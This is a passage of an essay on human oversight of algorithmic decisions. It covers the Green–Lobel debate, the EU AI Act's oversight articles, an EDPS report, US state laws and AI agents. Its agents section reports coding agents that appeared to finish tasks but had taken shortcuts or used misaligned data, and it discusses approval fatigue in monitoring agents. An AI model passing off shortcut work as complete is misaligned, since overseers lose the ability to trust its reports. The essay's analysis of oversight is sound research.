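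Detroit's experience is a reason to worry about this step. The city's Board of Police Commissioners approved the face recognition policy in 2019, and police wrongly arrested Woodruff under it. The approval was a poor test of Green's plan because, according to BridgeDetroit, police had already paid $1 million for the software and used it for nearly two years. But approval could fail even when it comes before a system is bought and used, because most voters will never face a bail hearing or a benefits investigation and may approve a system that mistreats the few who do.

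### Lobel's case for automation

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks lawmakers are making the opposite mistake. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that they judge AI by its failures in absolute terms and rarely ask whether people do worse. Where AI clearly does better, she wants the law to encourage or even require it, and sometimes to prohibit human intervention. Her precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet above one another if they use autopilot. (The pilots are still in the cockpit.)

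Lobel and Green agree that a human reviewer can make a good system worse, and the bottom-left cell of Green's table already lets an algorithm decide alone. They disagree mainly about who has to prove what. In the two cells where Green allows an algorithm to help, people keep deciding alone until research shows a benefit, but no judge had to pass a test before deciding on bail unaided. If a tool would reduce wrongful detention, Green's default leaves people wrongly in jail while the agency collects evidence. Green replies that an agency can be reformed without buying an algorithm. This is true, but it only helps if someone carries out those reforms.

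Lobel's evidence also has a gap. She writes that using algorithms such as COMPAS in criminal justice reduces overall racial bias. But judges see the score and then decide for themselves, and Kentucky's judges mostly declined to follow their tool's recommendations. The relevant comparison is between officials working alone and officials using the tool, which Green's trials would measure if they included a group working without it. Such a trial could also support Lobel's side by showing that the tool works best when nobody can override it.

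In support of self-driving vehicles, she also cites a government estimate that human error causes 94% of serious crashes. Green sees blaming drivers as another case of blame falling on the nearest person, because it obscures how carmakers and traffic engineers help create dangerous conditions. If a driver misses a badly placed sign, the crash may count as human error, but moving the sign might also have prevented it. Automation could still make roads much safer, but the 94% figure doesn't measure how many crashes it would prevent.

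But accuracy is not the only reason to want a person involved. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and felt that being evaluated by an algorithm was dehumanizing. Lobel sees much of this distrust as irrational and harmful, pointing to experiments in which patients gave up better care to have a human decide. She may be right about diagnosis, where the patient mostly wants the correct answer. But someone who has lost her benefits may also want to explain her circumstances to an official who has to respond.

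An official who hears appeals does a different job from a reviewer who approves outputs, because the appeal brings in information the system never had. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces its output, so most of his criticism doesn't apply to appeals. But the official needs the power to undo the decision. Williams put his case to a person, holding the photo of the thief next to his own face, and a detective seemed to accept that the computer had made a mistake. The charges still stood until two weeks after his arrest.

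## What have lawmakers and regulators done with the criticism?

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, three years after the op-ed. The Act kept the rule that people must be able to oversee high-risk systems, and it gave new duties to the organisations that use them. But it does not clearly require anyone to show that the overseers catch mistakes.

### Article 14, before and after

The table compares the 2021 draft with the text that became law. The enacted wording is on the *Article 14* and *Article 26* pages of the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

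| Subject | 2021 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | Overseers can "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. | Overseers can "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. |
| Automation bias | Overseers can remain aware that they may rely on the output too much. | No real change. |
| Overriding and stopping | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output and can stop the system. | The same, but the system must also halt in a safe state. |
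| Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition | Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. | Two people with competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. |
| Organisations that use the system | They follow the developer's instructions, including its oversight measures. | They must also assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support. |

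The Commission knew about automation bias before Green and Kak wrote, because the draft already had a clause on it. But the clause only requires developers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of the bias, which can persist despite training. A caseworker who knows that she trusts the system too much still doesn't know which of its scores are wrong.

The power to override addresses a different complaint, that a reviewer may have no real choice but to approve. This matters, but Kentucky's judges had that power and overrode their tool so often that they largely defeated its purpose.

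Article 26 is the biggest improvement on the draft. It makes the organisation responsible for choosing a competent overseer and supporting her, which makes it harder to blame a failure on the employee alone. But it leaves the organisation free to decide how to use its own staff and sets no rule on workload, so an overseer could have full authority to reverse a decision but only thirty seconds to read it.

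Requiring each person to confirm the match separately improves the two-person check. Suppose each checker would reject 60% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 16% of false matches would get past both. But the software picks faces because they resemble the suspect, so if one checker accepts a false match, the other often will too. In the worst case, both accept the same false matches, and 40% get through.

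The exemption is a larger problem, because it covers the police, whose mistakes with face recognition put Robert Williams in a cell. Article 26 separately requires police who search recorded footage to get approval from a court, or from an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review, unless they are making an initial identification of a possible suspect from verifiable facts about the crime. The search that led to Williams would probably have fallen under that exception. Police also may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based "solely" on the software's output. Detroit had a similar rule when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, and a line-up identification was enough to satisfy it.

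### What is the overseer for?

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft as an "anti-example" in their article on humans in the loop. They disagree about how much good AI will do, with Price more optimistic than Crootof. But they agree that lawmakers should decide what role the person has and then regulate the whole system of person, machine and organisation. Regulators already do this for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, which the article takes as its models.

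By that standard, the final Act is only a partial improvement. Article 14 says oversight should aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but it doesn't separate the jobs this might involve. Someone looking for individual errors needs the case file, while someone looking for racial bias needs statistics on thousands of cases, because one unfair score can look much like a fair one. An organisation could give both jobs to the same person without providing what she needs to do either.

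### Does anyone have to show that it works?

Article 14 requires developers to design systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. A developer must be able to show regulators that its system complies, but it might do this with a clear display, a stop button and a good manual. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires a trial with real staff to measure how many of the system's errors they catch and how many of its correct answers they wrongly override. Green had proposed such trials in his paper.

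Regulators or courts could still interpret "effectively" as requiring such evidence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system well enough. Technical standards might settle some of this, because a company that follows the official ones is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying both articles.

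Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In July, partly because the standards were late, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also replaced a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their understanding.

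Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore start using a hiring tool in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 14 if the design stayed much the same. The article does not yet apply to anyone, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

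### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The official document closest to Green's position is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. It describes twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight. Several also come up in the research on reviewers, such as the beliefs that automation doesn't influence human judgement and that a person and a machine together will outperform either one.

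The EDPS also questions the assumption that a decision stops being automated once a person supervises it. It recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's advice, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. This would close the loophole in rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions. But the EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, so it leaves Article 22 of the GDPR unchanged.

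The EDPS also describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that got different levels of help. Advisers had the power to change the result, but they had too many cases and little training, and some managers who feared scrutiny from above discouraged or forbade changes. An adviser forbidden to change results would clearly lack the authority that Article 26 requires, but it is less clear how many cases would be too many under the article.

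Some reviewers may be able to correct an unfair system but not want to. The EDPS cites an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. Better displays or training in automation bias wouldn't change those priorities. If a bank rewards staff for approving profitable loans, they have a reason not to correct a bias that makes the bank money.

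Most of the paper's remedies are sensible management. It recommends enough time for each case, practice with examples of the system failing, and protection for staff who override it. For important decisions, it suggests a second reviewer. It also recommends explaining the system's decisions, though it warns earlier that explanations can make people trust wrong answers. It acknowledges this tension but only advises designers to make explanations clear without making them too simple, which doesn't resolve it.

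Security screening offers a more promising idea. Some X-ray machines insert an image of a fake threat at unpredictable moments and then show the screener whether she caught it. The EDPS recommends this mainly to keep people alert, but it could also provide the measurement that the AI Act lacks. A benefits office could mix in old cases with known answers, some scored wrongly and some correctly. It would then learn how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct scores they wrongly change, which is enough to tell whether their review helps. Planted errors might be easier to spot than real ones, though, and the method would be harder to use in child welfare, where the right answer is often uncertain.

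Without such a test, override figures are hard to interpret. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS reasonably asks whether the officers were exercising their own judgement. But if the system is right 95% of the time, reviewers who made no mistakes would also follow it that often.

In its conclusion, the EDPS calls for standard ways to measure how well oversight works. It wants to ban systems that violate fundamental rights instead of relying on reviewers to correct them. Citing Green's paper, it also recommends "public evaluation and approval before deployment". However, the EDPS wants such review to complement human oversight, while Green would allow human oversight only where research shows it helps.

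### American laws

American legislators have mostly worked one sector at a time. Khan found that their laws and bills vary widely in wording, from "involvement" to "meaningful review", and in what they would require.

Virginia's 2025 criminal justice law is among the weakest. According to Khan, it prohibits AI from making important decisions without some "human involvement". That requirement would not have changed Eric Loomis's case, since a judge sentenced him. Some bills elsewhere would even reward a token review by exempting businesses from disclosing that AI wrote a healthcare document if a person had looked it over.

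A California employment bill would require much more. A manager could use an algorithm's recommendation when deciding whether to fire someone, but would also have to gather independent evidence about the worker. This is a better rule than requiring only review, because the manager may then have information that the algorithm lacks. The screeners in Allegheny County had such information when they caught some of their tool's errors. The manager would still see the recommendation, though, and might look mainly for evidence that supports it.

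Washington and Texas have restricted health insurers' use of algorithms to refuse treatment in different ways. Khan reports that a 2026 Washington law requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a benefit, while a 2025 Texas law prohibits using algorithms to deny benefits at all. The Texas law resembles Green's "red lines" and doesn't depend, as Washington's does, on a physician having the time and the will to disagree. Its disadvantage, as Lobel would point out, is that it keeps algorithms out even if people make more mistakes without them.

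State bills also address blame. One California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. Another would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI. An earlier version of this bill also prohibited performance targets that might pressure workers into accepting the AI's recommendations, but legislators removed that clause. It may have mattered more than the authority to override, because workers who miss their targets whenever they reject a recommendation will learn to accept what the system recommends.

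Unions support many of these bills partly because they protect jobs and professional judgement. That aim is legitimate, but it should be assessed separately from patient safety, because a law could keep nurses employed and in charge of their work without reducing the number of AI errors that reach patients.

Some states combine human review with inventories of AI systems and assessments of their effects. Spatola (2026), a social psychologist, argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that the review can still become "procedural theater". He reports that people in his own research relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and were worse at noticing even obvious errors when such a system later went wrong. He therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after long use. A trial before adoption, like the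 ones Green proposes, could miss this decline because the staff would be new to the system.

### AI agents

The laws and studies so far mostly concern systems that produce one score or recommendation at a time. An AI agent takes a goal, makes a plan and carries it out, perhaps by running code and editing files. OpenAI told users of the agent it launched in 2025 that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask permission before important actions and they could stop it at any time.

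In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that this control can be ineffective. A stop button is useful only to someone who can tell when to press it. They did fieldwork with a computational biology team that uses coding agents for routine laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot. The team then studies the results and logs. Sometimes an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review showed it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

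In science this can make a result worthless, because other researchers need to know that the method was sound. Checking the method means reconstructing what the agent did, which uses up some of the time the agent saved. The laboratory was unusual because its team was looking for failures and had the expertise to recognize them. An office worker who asks an agent to reorganize a spreadsheet will probably check the result much less closely.

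Passi and Singh describe a new version of the circular problem in the op-ed. People value agents because they work without constant supervision, so reviewing every action removes much of the benefit, but a user who reviews almost nothing isn't really overseeing the agent.

Asking for approval at every step is a poor compromise. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, one of them wrong, and the user mistakenly blocks 1% of the correct ones. She will block about two correct steps and catch at most one error, so her review would make things worse if all mistakes were equally serious. But blocking a harmless step usually wastes a minute, while letting an agent delete the wrong folder could destroy months of work. It makes more sense to ask for approval only at the few steps that would be hard to undo.

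Passi and Singh likewise want designers to choose where to slow an agent down. They would let users set limits before the agent starts, watch for serious problems while it works, and check its records afterwards. They also want the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them to share responsibility for failures. After an incident, for example, an organisation should be able to get the relevant records and an independent review.

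Frequent requests for approval can also cause what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they are approving. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that careless approvals could reinforce mistakes in later systems, since companies often train AI on human feedback.

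They admit that some of the evidence for lasting harm to people's thinking is early, and part of it is self-reported by users. Passi is an author of both papers, so the two are not fully independent. But the basic concern seems sound, because agents can produce work much faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies such as rotating overseers and training them to recognize fatigue. They also point out that people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a particular agent is possible at all, and list Green's work among the exceptions.

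### The influence of the op-ed

Most of the documented influence belongs to Green's paper. The EDPS cites it twice, and Crootof and colleagues cite it for the claim that more than forty American government policies require human involvement. (Green's collection also includes European rules such as the GDPR.)

There is much less evidence that the op-ed itself influenced lawmakers or regulators. AI Now and the Berkman Klein Center publicized it when it came out, but Kak worked at AI Now and Green had ties to Berkman Klein. The EDPS cites neither the op-ed nor Kak. Its warning that mistaken beliefs about oversight create a "false sense of security" resembles the op-ed's title, but the idea is too common for the similar wording to show where it came from.

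The same caution applies to the AI Act. The clauses on automation bias and overriding were already in the draft that Green and Kak criticized, so the op-ed can't have inspired them. The later requirement for competent overseers with real authority fits their criticism, but other researchers were making similar points, and no lawmaker seems to have publicly credited the op-ed. Kak's later work for the Federal Trade Commission gave her a way to influence policy directly, but it isn't evidence that the op-ed changed any rule.
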